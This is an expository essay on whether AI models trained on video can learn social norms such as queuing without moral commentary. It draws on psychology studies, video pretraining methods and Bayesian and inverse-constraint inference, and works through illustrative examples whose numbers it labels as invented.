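# Can Video Teach Social Norms Without the Moral Commentary Found in Text?

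## What a social norm is, and what it means for video to convey one

Social norms are the informal rules that govern conduct in a group, such as waiting one's turn or keeping quiet in a library. Language models are trained on text, in which people say what is rude or unfair and often explain why. Developers now also train models on large amounts of video, partly to build robots and other agents that will act among people, but video mostly shows what people do. Whether a model can learn a norm from it depends a good deal on what we count as learning a norm.

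An hour of silent film from a fixed camera at a bus stop might show people arriving one at a time, standing behind whoever came last, and boarding in that order. A viewer who had never heard of queues could soon predict where the next person will stand, but would find it harder to tell whether anyone has to stand there. People might line up that way because the pavement is narrow, or to stay in the shade. If a man then walks straight to the front and gets on, and a woman behind him shakes her head, she may be objecting to him, or she may have noticed that the bus is full.

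### Norms, habits and what most people do

A social norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and disapprove of one another for breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that if a norm were only a pattern of behaviour, nothing would separate a shared rule of fairness from the collective morning habit of brushing one's teeth. People brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose definition the entry sets out, therefore traces compliance to the beliefs that enough people in the group conform and that enough of them expect you to conform too. They may also be ready to apply a sanction, meaning a response that rewards or penalises an act, from a frown or silence to exclusion or punishment. Bicchieri treats the sanction as optional but the beliefs as essential, and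 a camera cannot record beliefs.

Psychologists make a related distinction between descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do in a given situation, and injunctive norms, which are what most people in the group think one should or should not do. People tend to do what they approve of, so the two usually coincide and are easy to confuse.

Littering shows that what people do can differ from what they approve of. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) watched 139 hospital visitors return to their cars in a parking garage and find a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin in sight. The experimenters had littered the floor with wrappers and cigarette ends for some visitors and swept it clean for others. In the littered garage, 41% dropped the handbill on the ground, against 11% in the clean one, a statistically significant difference.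 Within the littered garage, the figure was 54% among visitors who had just seen a stranger drop a handbill and 32% among those who saw no one litter, but this difference was not significant on its own. Visitors littered despite a rule against it that Cialdini and colleagues describe as strongly and widely held. A 2021 replication, summarised in FORRT's teaching text *Social Norms*, again found that the state of the surroundings mattered, and that even a single piece of litter could lead people to break the rule.

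A model trained on film of that littered garage would have seen many people break a rule, and in one condition most people broke it. It would have learned the descriptive norm correctly but gotten the injunctive norm backwards.

### Five things a learner might acquire

A learner watching the bus stop might acquire knowledge of how people usually behave there, that they disapprove of a breach, what the rule's limits are, or why the rule exists. The learner might also acquire a disposition to follow the rule. A learner can acquire one of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

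The easiest thing to check is whether the model has learned what people usually do. A researcher can stop the film as a newcomer approaches the queue and see whether the model predicts that she will go to the back. A correct prediction shows only that the model has learned the descriptive norm. *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) compares this kind of expectation to a weather forecast, which is mistaken if the weather turns out differently. Someone with a normative expectation would instead fault the newcomer for walking to the front. Developmental psychologists often measure how long an infant looks at an unexpected event, but Schmidt and Rakoczy argue that such measures alone cannot distinguish "she will" from "she ought to". The same objection applies to the size of a video model's prediction error, which is the nearest equivalent.

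To test whether a model has learned that people disapprove of an act, we need to compare two equally rare events, such as one passenger joining a queue in a wetsuit and another pushing in. A model that has learned only how rare the events are will treat them alike. One that has learned about disapproval should predict that people will object to the queue-jumper and at most stare at the wetsuit, even in a kind of queue where it has never seen anyone push in. This still only involves learning a fact about a group, not accepting its rule, just as an anthropologist can know a rule without intending to follow it.

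Norms also have limits, meaning cases where breaking the rule is acceptable. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked 301 people to judge 25 reasons for skipping a queue, including a customer who has dropped a soup spoon, a diabetic who urgently needs sugar and a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes. The reasons varied in how acceptable people found them, and no simple version of "don't cut in" fitted the answers. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022), in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, used material closer to the bus stop film, showing 58 people clips from a video game in which characters queue for water. When one character left the line and went straight to the only well, viewers found this acceptable in 28% of trials. When the water was a stream with room for everybody, or there were wells to spare, the figure was 89.1%. The character's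 movement looks much the same in both situations. A learner that had learned "never leave the line" would misjudge the stream, so evidence about a norm's limits has to come from pairs of cases like these.

Kwon and colleagues explain the difference by the reason for the rule. A queue treats everyone's claim to the water as equal, so leaving it is fine when everyone could do the same without harm. Awad and colleagues' survey of queue-skipping supports this explanation. Of the questions they asked about each case, the one most strongly correlated with people's verdicts was how much worse off others would be if everyone in that situation cut in. A learner that understands the reason can work out the rule's limits in unfamiliar cases. Those are the cases worth testing, because a learner that has only memorised a list of exceptions will do just as well on the cases on that list.

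One can also ask directly for the reason behind an action. *EGONORMIA*, a benchmark of questions about first-person video clips by Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), scores the choice of action and the choice of justification separately. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the right action on 60.2% of the questions, but both the right action and the right justification on only 50.0%. So on about one question in ten, it chose the right action but the wrong justification. Choosing a justification from a written list tests language skills as well as understanding of the norm.

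Being disposed to follow a rule is different from knowing it, because an agent can describe a rule perfectly and still not follow it. Many of the drivers in the garage presumably knew that littering was wrong. We can tell whether a robot sent to buy coffee has the disposition by what it does when cutting the line would finish the errand sooner and nobody seems likely to object.

Good behaviour can also mislead, because an agent can act in accordance with a rule without following it. Schmidt and Rakoczy give the example of a toddler who happens to move a pawn one square forward. One way to detect an agent that merely copies others is to change what the others do. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* reports that drawing people's attention to the injunctive norm reduced littering in both clean and littered places, while drawing attention to the descriptive norm had a much less general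 effect. An agent that has adopted the rule should likewise avoid littering even where others have littered. This test is not conclusive, though, because people who understand a norm also relax it when nobody else is keeping it. In the water game, acceptance of leaving a line that was needed rose from 28% to 72% when all eight characters left it. An agent that changes its behaviour to match the crowd may therefore still have learned the norm.

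### How models learn from text and from video

A language model learns by predicting text. Training splits documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each token that comes next. Recent models train on tens of trillions of tokens. That text includes a great deal of moral commentary, meaning words that state a rule, judge an act or give the reason for the judgement. To predict how a complaint about a queue-jumper will continue, the model has to learn which acts people call rude and what reasons they give. This is prediction in the same sense as a weather forecast, except that what the model predicts includes people's judgements.

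Video pretraining applies the same idea to footage. A model trains on large amounts of video, usually by predicting missing or later content, before it is trained for a specific task. The clips need no labels because the footage itself contains the right answers. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as turning unlabelled experience into "dense supervision".

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model in this way on more than a million hours of internet video without any language. Their method cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 pixels square, and hides some of them. An encoder network turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers that represent their content. A second network predicts the numbers for the hidden blocks, and training reduces its error. The model doesn't have to reproduce every pixel, so it can ignore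 details that no one could predict, like the position of each blade of grass. Assran and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it may matter for norms, because the model could also ignore a frown that follows only some breaches.

A model like this is about as close as research comes to a viewer with no language, but it can't answer questions about rudeness or anything else. To get answers, Assran and colleagues had to connect it to a language model, so any answer about queue-jumping could have come from the text the language model was trained on.

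Most vision-language models, which take images or video together with text, start from that position. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which uses a small connecting layer to attach a vision encoder to a language model already trained on text, then trains the combination on examples with instructions. The video is mainly paired with written captions or questions and answers. Hwang and colleagues instead trained on raw video without captions, but they too began with a language model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. After nearly seven million clips, its scores on video questions had risen by 2.9 points on average. It scored 44.5% on SIQA, a written test of common sense about social situations, against 44.2% for the same model without the video. That is weak evidence about norms, since the test isn't specifically about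 them and the model is small. The clips also had only one frame every five seconds, which can easily miss a brief expression such as a dirty look.

Models that generate video also use language. *Tiresias* (2026), which predicts what a robot's camera will record next, builds on an existing video generator and steers it with a written instruction passed through a text encoder. When someone reports that a "video model" understands queues, we should first ask what text went into it.

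### Whether watching could be enough

On one view, conduct shown without commentary doesn't settle what is right or wrong. Any amount of film of people standing in line is consistent with either a rule or a habit. Reactions to breaches would help if they were dependable, but often nobody reacts. The psychologist Stanley Milgram had assistants step into 129 queues around New York, between the third and fourth person, with a neutral "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here". According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, anyone reacted on only about half of the occasions, even counting dirty looks, and people in the queue threw the intruder out on 10%. Film of the other half would show a breach followed by nothing, which is also how permitted conduct looks. Yet people who don't react may still mind. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, found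 that intrusions upset fans in an overnight line even when they happened behind them and so didn't delay them.

Some norms leave even less to film. The Ik, a people whom an anthropologist studied during a famine, hunted alone to avoid having to share their catch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that a norm can explain behavior even when nobody is seen obeying it. A video would have shown people hunting alone and not sharing, but not the rule requiring them to share, which explained why they hunted alone.

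The opposing view starts from how people learn norms, since hardly anyone is taught how close to stand to a stranger. Children pick up much of what they need to know about norms without deliberate teaching, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), and by the age of two or three they object when others break the rules. Adults enforce norms partly through body language, which a camera records. It is also unsettled whether minds store norms as sentences. If they stored norms only in a natural language such as English, infants and animals could have none. Some researchers propose that norms rest instead on the kind of internal model that guides skilled action. Text also has gaps, and Rezaei and colleagues think the web data used to train vision-language models contains few examples of reasoning about norms in physical settings.

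Milgram's figures can also support the case for video. If people react to half of all intrusions but almost never to someone joining at the back, that difference is a strong signal, and a model that watches thousands of queues doesn't need to see a reaction every time. The argument that conduct leaves right and wrong undetermined is strongest when the video shows nobody breaking the rule or nobody visibly objecting. It is weaker when the video includes reactions, at least about whether people disapprove. It still mostly applies to why they disapprove, because a shaken head doesn't show the reason.

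Learning a norm from video therefore depends heavily on what the learner can already do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone new to a community must be able to see some behaviour as governed by a rule before inferring which rule it is. Children can do this, but researchers still dispute whether the ability is inborn or comes from general learning. Training a model to fill in hidden blocks of video does not obviously provide it. A model built on a language model may well have already acquired it from text, so its success would be weak evidence of what the video taught it. Learning norms from video also depends on how often ordinary footage shows both a breach and a reaction that a viewer could read, which can only be determined by examining the footage.

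## Checking what the footage shows: conduct, reactions and speech

Suppose a passenger at the bus stop films the man walking to the front of the queue and posts the clip online with the title "Rudest man in town". In the clip, a woman tells him there is a queue, and viewers argue in the comments about whether he had an excuse. A security camera above the same stop would record his walk and perhaps someone shaking their head, but none of the words. Some video therefore has plenty of moral commentary and some has none. To judge what a model could have learned, we need to know which kind it trained on and how much of each recording the developers kept.

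### Conduct and faces

Ordinary footage mostly shows people following the rules. This compliance is easy to film, but it is also easy to miscount because a clip is informative only if someone in it had a chance to break the rule. A man waiting alone at a bus stop, for example, can't jump the queue. Some compliance also can't be seen because it consists of not doing something. People on a train mostly don't read their neighbours' messages or ask strangers what they earn, but footage of them shows only that they are sitting there.

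Breaches are rarer, and recognising one often requires knowing what happened before the clip starts. A woman who steps into the middle of a line may be pushing in, or she may be returning to a place her husband has kept for her.

Disapproving faces and gestures are even harder to capture because they are brief and people often direct them away from the camera. A camera high on a wall mostly records the tops of heads. A head-worn camera works better when the wearer breaks a rule, since people who object may look straight at it, but it doesn't show the wearer's own face when someone else cuts in line.

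### When bystanders step in

A camera is much less likely to miss a bystander who steps between two people. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 conflicts recorded by security cameras in central Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. The camera operators were told to record every public conflict, from animated disagreements to serious violence. Four research assistants counted the bystanders who made calming gestures, blocked or pulled away an aggressor, or comforted or helped a victim. At least one bystander intervened in one of these ways in 90.9% of the conflicts.

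In Milgram's queues, by contrast, people reacted to only about half of the intrusions. Fights are more alarming than queue-jumping, and these fights also had an average of 16 bystanders. Each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. But fewer than four people per conflict intervened on average, so most bystanders in this footage did nothing that the assistants counted as intervening.

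An intervention also isn't always a sanction. A hand on an angry man's shoulder shows that someone wants him to stop, but not whether he started the fight or what rule he broke. Philpot and colleagues were studying help, so they counted people who comforted a victim and left out those who intervened aggressively, some of whom may have been punishing someone.

The operators typically began recording these clips when they noticed signs of trouble, such as an angry posture. If a fight began because someone pushed in at a taxi rank, the recording may well start after the push. The clips also leave out the evenings when people waited for taxis without incident, so they can't show how common fights are. They have no sound, so nobody could count a bystander who only shouted "calm down".

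Still, cameras seem to catch reactions that written records miss. Philpot and colleagues cite an older study of official case files, in which bystanders tried to mediate in 10.8% of incidents, and a later study of police files, in which they intervened in 73.8%. Observers in bars saw bystanders calm things down in 26.2% to 39.5% of assaults. The studies covered different incidents and used different definitions, but Philpot and colleagues suspect that studies based on files or on-the-spot observation underestimate how often people step in. A model that learned about street fights only from written reports might underestimate it too.

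### Punishment on screen

Some consequences come long after the act, such as a thief going to prison or friends no longer inviting someone. Continuous footage of one place rarely follows anyone long enough to show them. Film and television do, but writers decide what happens to the wrongdoers.

Television programmes often show violence with no immediate consequences. The *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (1997) covered about 2,500 hours of television, with 2,693 programmes sampled at random from 23 American channels. In most violent scenes the perpetrators went unpunished, and violent programmes rarely had an anti-violence theme. According to the Union of International Associations, three quarters of violent acts on television go unpunished. Victims often seem unaffected as well. *Media Violence*, an appendix to a US Surgeon General's report, gives figures from the same research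 project showing that 58% of violent interactions showed no pain and 47% showed no harm. Only 16% of violent programmes showed realistic long-term consequences.

Hwang (2001), in *Violence on American Television*, a thesis that reanalyses the project's third year, explains that coders rated punishment scene by scene and then separately rated the pattern of punishment across the whole programme. A bank robber who escapes in the first scene and goes to prison in the last could therefore count as unpunished in the first. A person watching the whole film can connect the two scenes, but a model that trains on clips a few seconds long cannot, so the scene-by-scene figure is the relevant one for such a model.

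Television also punishes some characters more than others. Hwang cites a 1987 analysis which found that prime-time programmes presented 92% of heroes' violent acts as rewarded and 97% as justified. Wilson, Colvin and Smith (2002) report in *Engaging in violence on American television* that child characters who commit violence are less likely to be punished than adult ones. Someone who knew about violence only from television might conclude that people mind it mainly when villains do it. Wilson (2008) points out in *Media and children's aggression, fear and altruism (Part 1)* that a lack of punishment can act as a tacit reward for child viewers. A model that only predicts what comes next isn't rewarded in this way, but it would still learn to predict that violence goes unpunished.

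YouTube had much less violence than television, at least in 2009, when researchers collected the 2,520 videos analysed in *The (Non)Violent World of YouTube* (2012). About 13% of the videos contained any violence, compared with about 70% of prime-time television shows, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource. Among amateurs' own videos, the share was about 7%. Negative reactions to violence on YouTube also outnumbered positive ones, which makes this footage a better source of evidence about disapproval. But 1.3% of the videos contained nearly half of the violent acts, and the ten most violent were all recordings of people playing video games, according to Pacific Standard's *In a Violent Media World, YouTube is an Oasis*. A developer who doesn't filter out such recordings would be teaching the model largely about game characters.

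These counts all concern violence, and we shouldn't assume that similar rates hold for milder breaches like interrupting or pushing in.

### Speech, titles and comments

Most of the moral commentary in video is in the speech. People on camera argue and apologise, parents tell children to say thank you, and narrators judge the people they are filming.

Zellers, Lu and colleagues kept the speech in the 20 million YouTube videos they collected for *MERLOT Reserve*. They divided each video into segments, five seconds long by default, and took a single frame, the sound and an automatic transcript of any speech from each. During training they hid a quarter of the pieces of text and sound, and the model had to pick the missing piece from many others. If the missing piece is "excuse me, there's a line", the model does better by linking those words to a picture of someone pushing in. Because it learns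 the conduct and the commentary together, its success wouldn't show that conduct alone was enough to teach the norm. Zellers and colleagues also trained the model on written text from the web.

A transcript alone loses the tone of voice, which can turn "thanks a lot" from gratitude into a complaint. Zellers and colleagues found that learning to predict sound rewarded the model for recognising what people feel and towards whom. But in an early comparison, adding sound raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.7% on multiple-choice questions about film stills, and those questions test common sense in general.

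We can't use this collection to estimate how much online video contains speech. Zellers and colleagues chose videos with English subtitles and favoured large channels that earn money, so silent clips and private individuals' recordings are presumably scarce in it. A proper estimate would need a random sample of all online video. Even that would be a poor guide to the amount of moral commentary, because people can talk at length, in a cooking video for example, without judging anyone. Transcribing a sample and counting the moral judgements per hour would be more useful.

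Other models learn from less of each video. MERLOT, the predecessor of MERLOT Reserve, learned from frames and transcripts but not from sound. V-JEPA 2, the model that fills in hidden blocks of video, learned from frames alone. Security footage like that of the street fights may have been recorded without sound.

Written captions, which many vision-language models train on, can carry moral commentary even when they seem descriptive. "A man walks to the front of the line" and "a man pushes in" could describe the same clip, but the second implies that he broke a norm. An auditor who searches captions only for words like "rude" and "wrong" would miss that judgment.

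Titles and viewers' comments are more openly judgemental, and researchers such as Thelwall, Sud and Vis study comments to learn how audiences react. MERLOT Reserve takes neither titles nor comments as input. A vision-language model may still have been trained on comments during text pretraining, separately from the videos they were about.

### What people write down and what they film

Writers tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what readers would take for granted. Someone might write an angry review of a bakery where a customer pushed in, but hardly anyone writes to report that everybody waited their turn. A model that took text as a record of how often things happen would greatly overestimate how common queue-jumping is. A fixed camera above the bakery's counter also records the mornings when nobody pushes in, so it shows queue-jumping in its true proportion, but it could run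 for days without recording anyone objecting.

Video that people choose to share is closer to text in this respect. People film and post what strikes them, and a man pushing into a queue is more striking than a man waiting in one. But they also share striking things that aren't wrong, such as weddings, goals and cats. The 2009 sample of YouTube is some evidence of this, because even when users uploaded material from professional media, they mostly chose non-violent material.

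Drama and comedy depend on people behaving badly, so fiction adds norm violations that nobody really committed. In VideoNorms (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of labelled television clips, 39.1% of the American cases and 20.0% of the Chinese ones were violations. These figures describe eight shows and the norms that a model and human annotators identified in them, so they aren't estimates of how often Americans or Chinese people violate norms.

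Pranks are also staged, but only partly. When a prankster pushes into a real queue while a friend films, the strangers' annoyance is genuine, much as it was when Milgram's assistants did the same. Prank videos could be good evidence of how people object, if the editor hasn't cut everyone who kept quiet. In a sitcom, the annoyance is scripted too, and a laugh track may make the rudeness seem welcome.

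### An audit of queuing

Auditors can measure these differences before anyone trains a model. For queuing, they might take 1,000 clips from a fixed camera and 1,000 from a video-sharing site, all showing people waiting for something. They would count an opportunity whenever someone arrives while others are waiting and could walk past them. A breach occurs when the new arrival goes ahead of someone already there. A visible reaction occurs when anyone nearby frowns, shakes their head, gestures or tries to block the way within ten seconds. A spoken judgement is any moral commentary on the soundtrack.

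The auditors should also note whether the camera shows the people nearby clearly enough to tell if they reacted. Otherwise they will mix up cases where nobody objected with cases where the footage could not have shown an objection. It also helps to have two people code some of the same clips separately, as Philpot and colleagues did with 24 of theirs. Whoever judges the faces should ideally not see what the newcomer did, because it is easy to read annoyance into a blank expression once you know that someone pushed in.

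The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Count (invented) | 1,000 fixed-camera clips | 1,000 shared clips |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to jump the queue | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Breaches | 60 (1.5%) | 480 (40%) |
| Breaches with the people nearby in clear view | 45 | 400 |
| Visible reactions to those breaches | 18 (40%) | 300 (75%) |
| People joining the back, with those nearby in clear view | 2,600 | 500 |
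| Visible reactions to those people | 26 (1%) | 25 (5%) |
| Breaches with a spoken judgement | no sound | 240 |
| Spoken judgements that give a reason | no sound | 40 |

The fixed-camera clips are good evidence for the descriptive norm. Of 4,000 people who could have jumped the queue, 98.5% didn't. A model could learn to predict that people won't jump the queue even from footage with no breaches, but that footage would contain no examples of how people respond to one.

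The 60 breaches make that possible, though in 15 of them the camera doesn't show the people nearby. Someone reacted in 18 of the other 45, or 40%, compared with 1% when people joined the back. The comparison matters because if people frowned at 40% of all arrivals on a cold morning, you couldn't learn anything about queue-jumping from their frowns. A learner could use the gap between 40% and 1% as evidence of disapproval, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else could explain the gap.

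The same 45 breaches are too few to show the rule's exceptions. Suppose that five of them involved an obvious excuse, such as a child about to be sick, and that nobody reacted to any of the five. The auditors would need to find more such cases before concluding that people accept the excuse. Even if people objected to excused breaches as often as to others, there would be about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of seeing no reaction to any of the five.

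A model trained only on the shared clips would predict that two in five arrivals push in and that someone objects three times out of four. These rates are too high because people post clips in which something happens. But the shared clips also contain hundreds of reactions to learn from, and the only spoken judgements. A developer could reasonably use the fixed camera to learn how often people push in and object, and the shared clips to learn what an objection looks and sounds like.

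Finally, the auditors should repeat the count on the material the model receives. If training uses one frame every five seconds, a frown that lasts one second has a one in five chance of appearing, so about four of the fixed camera's 18 reactions would remain. Reactions to people joining the back would fall from 26 to about five. The gap would remain, and the developer could make up the loss by using roughly five times as much footage. But removing the sound from the shared clips would delete all 240 spoken judgements, including the 40 that give a reason, and adding more silent footage wouldn't replace them.

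## Working out which norms can be inferred from conduct

An audit shows how many acts and reactions the footage contains, but we still have to work out how strongly they support a norm. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) illustrates the problem with a visitor to a cafeteria in a foreign country. The visitor notices a place to return trays but no sign about it. One customer carries a tray across the room to return it. People there may expect one another to return trays, or this customer may just like to. A second customer leaves without returning a tray, which makes a norm seem less likely. Then a third loudly scolds the second, and the visitor can be fairly sure that there is a norm, even without understanding what was said.

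### Three returned trays and a frown

We can put numbers on this reasoning with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief when new evidence comes in:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation with the norm ÷ chance of it without the norm)

Suppose the visitor starts with a probability of 0.3 that the cafeteria has a norm of returning trays. If it does, 95% of customers return theirs. If it doesn't, 30% still do, because they like to clean up after themselves. These numbers are invented, like the others in the table.

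| What the visitor sees | Chance with the norm | Chance without it | Probability of the norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.30 |
| A customer returns a tray | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Another returns one | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Another returns one | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Someone leaves a tray | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| A bystander frowns at that person | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

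Each return is about 3.2 times as likely with the norm as without it, so three returns multiply the odds by about 32, from 0.43 to 13.6, a probability of 0.93. Seeing one person leave a tray undoes most of this increase, because only 5% of customers would do that with the norm, against 70% without it. The frown then raises the visitor's belief above its level before the tray was left. It multiplies the odds by 20, because 40% of breaches draw a frown with the norm, while people hardly ever frown at someone for leaving a tray without it.

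If nobody had frowned, the probability would have fallen further, to 0.37. Silence after a breach is evidence against a norm, but weak evidence when most people keep quiet anyway, as they often did in Milgram's queues.

Now suppose the rack is right beside the exit, so that 90% of customers would return their trays even without a norm. Three returns then raise the probability only from 0.30 to 0.34. The film looks much the same in both cafeterias, because a camera can't record what customers would have done without a norm. Following a rule is good evidence for it only when people would otherwise often have done something else. But if a fourth customer leaves a tray and someone frowns, the probability rises to 0.83, almost entirely because of the frown.

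The calculation also assumes that the three customers decided independently. If they were friends copying the first one, or if one regular returned a tray on three different days, the three returns would be little more evidence than one, and the probability would stay near 0.58. Tan and Ong's approach relies on a norm applying to everyone in the place, whereas a desire belongs to one person. A norm is therefore a better explanation when several unconnected people do the same thing. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews ways for software agents to identify a society's norms by observing it, treats distinguishing individual norms from societal ones as a separate research question.

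The result also depends on the starting probability. A visitor from a country where everyone returns their trays might start at 0.8 and reach 0.93 after seeing a single return. Young children also seem to start high, since they readily assume a norm after watching one act.

### How closely people reason this way

To test whether people draw conclusions like these, Tan and Ong showed 200 Americans two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a restaurant meal and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street and Darcy sees it. Some participants supplied the inputs for the calculation, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there was a norm of returning trays but Bailey didn't want to. Tan and Ong then compared the results with other participants' conclusions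 about the norms and what the characters wanted.

The calculated conclusions closely matched participants' judgements. In the version that Tan and Ong favour, a norm influences both what people want and what they do, and the average correlation was 0.939, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two variants, in which the norm influenced only actions or only desires, did almost as well, at 0.931 and 0.905. As in the cafeteria, participants became less sure of a norm after seeing someone break it and surer again after a rebuke.

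These correlations are limited evidence that people treat norms as a separate cause. In the tray story, a model with desires but no norms scored 0.944, the same as the favoured version. Leaving out norms made the predictions clearly worse only in the littering story, where the correlation fell from 0.934 to 0.772. The participants' other answers are better evidence. They thought Bailey would be more likely to return the tray if there was a norm, whether or not Bailey wanted to return it.

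Many participants were also sure from the start that the norms existed, so Tan and Ong could easily see belief fall after a breach but had trouble detecting any rise after someone complied. They suggest repeating the experiment in a less familiar setting. The participants' task was also easier because the question named the norm to consider. Someone watching silent film of a cafeteria would have to think of "return your tray" as a possible rule before giving it any probability.

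### Inferring a prohibition from what people avoid

A camera can at least record someone returning a tray, but obeying a prohibition often involves no visible act. To infer a prohibition from video, we therefore have to know how often people would do the prohibited thing if it were allowed.

Suppose people crossing a park could save a minute by walking over a war memorial, and would do so on 20% of trips if there were no norm against it. The chance that they would go round it 20 times in a row is then about 1.15%. If there is a norm and everyone obeys it, the chance is 100%, so seeing 20 such trips favours a norm by a factor of about 87. In general, if people would otherwise take a shortcut on a share p of trips, n trips without it favour a prohibition by a factor of (1/(1 − p))ⁿ.

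If the shortcut saves almost no time, people might take it on only 1% of trips even when nobody minds. The same 20 trips then favour a prohibition by a factor of 1.2. It would take about 444 trips to get as much evidence as 20 trips gave before.

Conduct gives little evidence of norms against wrongs that people are rarely tempted to commit. Thousands of hours of film from a bus stop might show nobody biting a stranger, but hardly anyone there wants to, so the film is poor evidence of a norm against it. Some of the gravest wrongs are also acts that most people never want to commit. A model might see almost no murders and almost nobody wearing a wetsuit on the bus, and so have little reason to conclude that people object more to murder.

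The shortcut calculation comes from inverse constraint learning, a method that uses people's behavior to infer the rules or obstacles that limit them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model of what people are trying to achieve, such as reaching a goal by a short route. The model gives better routes a higher probability. Their program then looks for the prohibition that would rule out the largest share of the expected routes but none that people took. In the park, that share is p.

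In a test of the method, simulated agents travelled across a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, the program found several of the hidden constraints, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move the agents would almost never have made anyway.

Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Their program compared these walks with the usual preferences it had learned from recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. It correctly inferred that something was in the middle, but it also marked three squares that weren't part of the obstacle.

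The method does not distinguish norms from obstacles or other physical limits. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car stays below a certain speed because of a speed limit, and below a certain acceleration because its engine can't manage more. The recordings show only that the car never exceeds either limit. Other drivers' reactions can help distinguish the two, because they may glare at someone who speeds but have no need to enforce the limits of an engine.

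Ordinary footage rarely meets the method's other requirements, one of which is that nobody in the demonstrations breaks the rule. A single child running across the memorial would make the program drop the prohibition. We can relax this requirement by assuming that people break the norm on 1% of trips. Twenty trips without a breach then favour the norm by a factor of about 71. If someone crosses the memorial on one of those trips, the factor falls to about 3. Scobee and Sastry say that their method needs an extension of this kind.

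The program also needs limits on which prohibitions it may consider. Otherwise, the best explanation of any set of recordings is that everything people didn't do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by adding one simple prohibition at a time and stopping when the next would explain little more. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach that comes close to this extreme, treating any conduct unlike the demonstrations as unsafe. The learner then doesn't need to know what the demonstrators wanted, but it can only recombine what it has already seen, so it may do badly at anything new.

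Most methods require knowing what people want, because they can't estimate p otherwise. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) takes the same idea further for simulated robots. Its program uses only safe demonstrations to learn how the robot moves. It then generates similar movements that would have earned a higher reward and treats the demonstrator's avoidance of them as a sign of a constraint. Nobody has to film anything unsafe, but the main version of the program requires a known reward.

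For video of people, the chance p that someone would cross the ground if no norm existed has to be guessed. If the ground around the memorial is muddy, people may stay off it to protect their shoes, which would make p much lower than a map suggests. A learner that doesn't know about the mud will see strong evidence of a norm where there is hardly any.

### Explanations that fit the same footage

More footage usually helps a learner choose between two explanations of conduct, but not when both predict the same footage. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds between them by one after each observation, so the odds never change.

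This matters for telling a norm from a habit. The visitor to the cafeteria compared a norm with only one alternative, in which 30% of customers returned their trays. Suppose the visitor also considers a third possibility, that nearly everyone returns trays out of habit and nobody minds if you don't. The visitor starts with probabilities of 0.3 for the norm, 0.2 for the habit and 0.5 for neither. 95% of customers return their trays under either the norm or the habit.

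After three returns, the probability of the norm is 0.58 rather than 0.93, because the probability of the habit has also risen, to 0.39. A thousand more returns would rule out "neither", but the norm would still be only 1.5 times as likely as the habit, as it was at the beginning, so returns alone could never raise its probability above 0.6. Seeing someone leave a tray doesn't help separate the two either, since that is equally rare under both. The frown does help, because people would almost never frown if returning trays were only a habit. It raises the odds of norm over habit from 1.5 to 30, and after three returns, a left tray and a frown, the norm's probability is 0.93.

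So conduct can establish the descriptive norm very firmly while leaving the injunctive norm as uncertain as before. To judge whether a video-trained agent has learned the injunctive norm, evaluators need to know how many breaches it saw and how clearly people reacted to them. The number of hours of compliant behaviour it watched is almost irrelevant to that judgment.

People's reactions don't always show the reason for a norm. Suppose one visitor thinks people return trays to save the staff work, and another thinks they do it to keep the birds away. Both expect the same returns and the same frowns, so a year of film from that cafeteria won't show which of them is right. They would disagree about a cafeteria with plenty of staff and no birds, so the useful footage is of unusual cases. A one-sentence explanation of the norm could also settle the question.

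Liu and colleagues call inverse constraint learning ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. In their example, travellers always take a detour worth 9 instead of a shortcut worth 10. The shortcut may be forbidden, or it may carry a penalty of, say, 1.5, which makes it worth only 8.5. In a new place where the detour is longer and worth only 8, a learner that inferred a prohibition will still take the detour, while one that inferred a penalty will take the shortcut.

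A coffee-buying robot could learn that pushing into a queue is forbidden, or only that it carries a penalty. In the first case it will wait however urgent the errand, while in the second it will push in once the coffee matters enough. Neither is quite right, given the excuses for pushing in that people accepted in Awad and colleagues' survey. Film of ordinary queues might not show which one the robot had learned.

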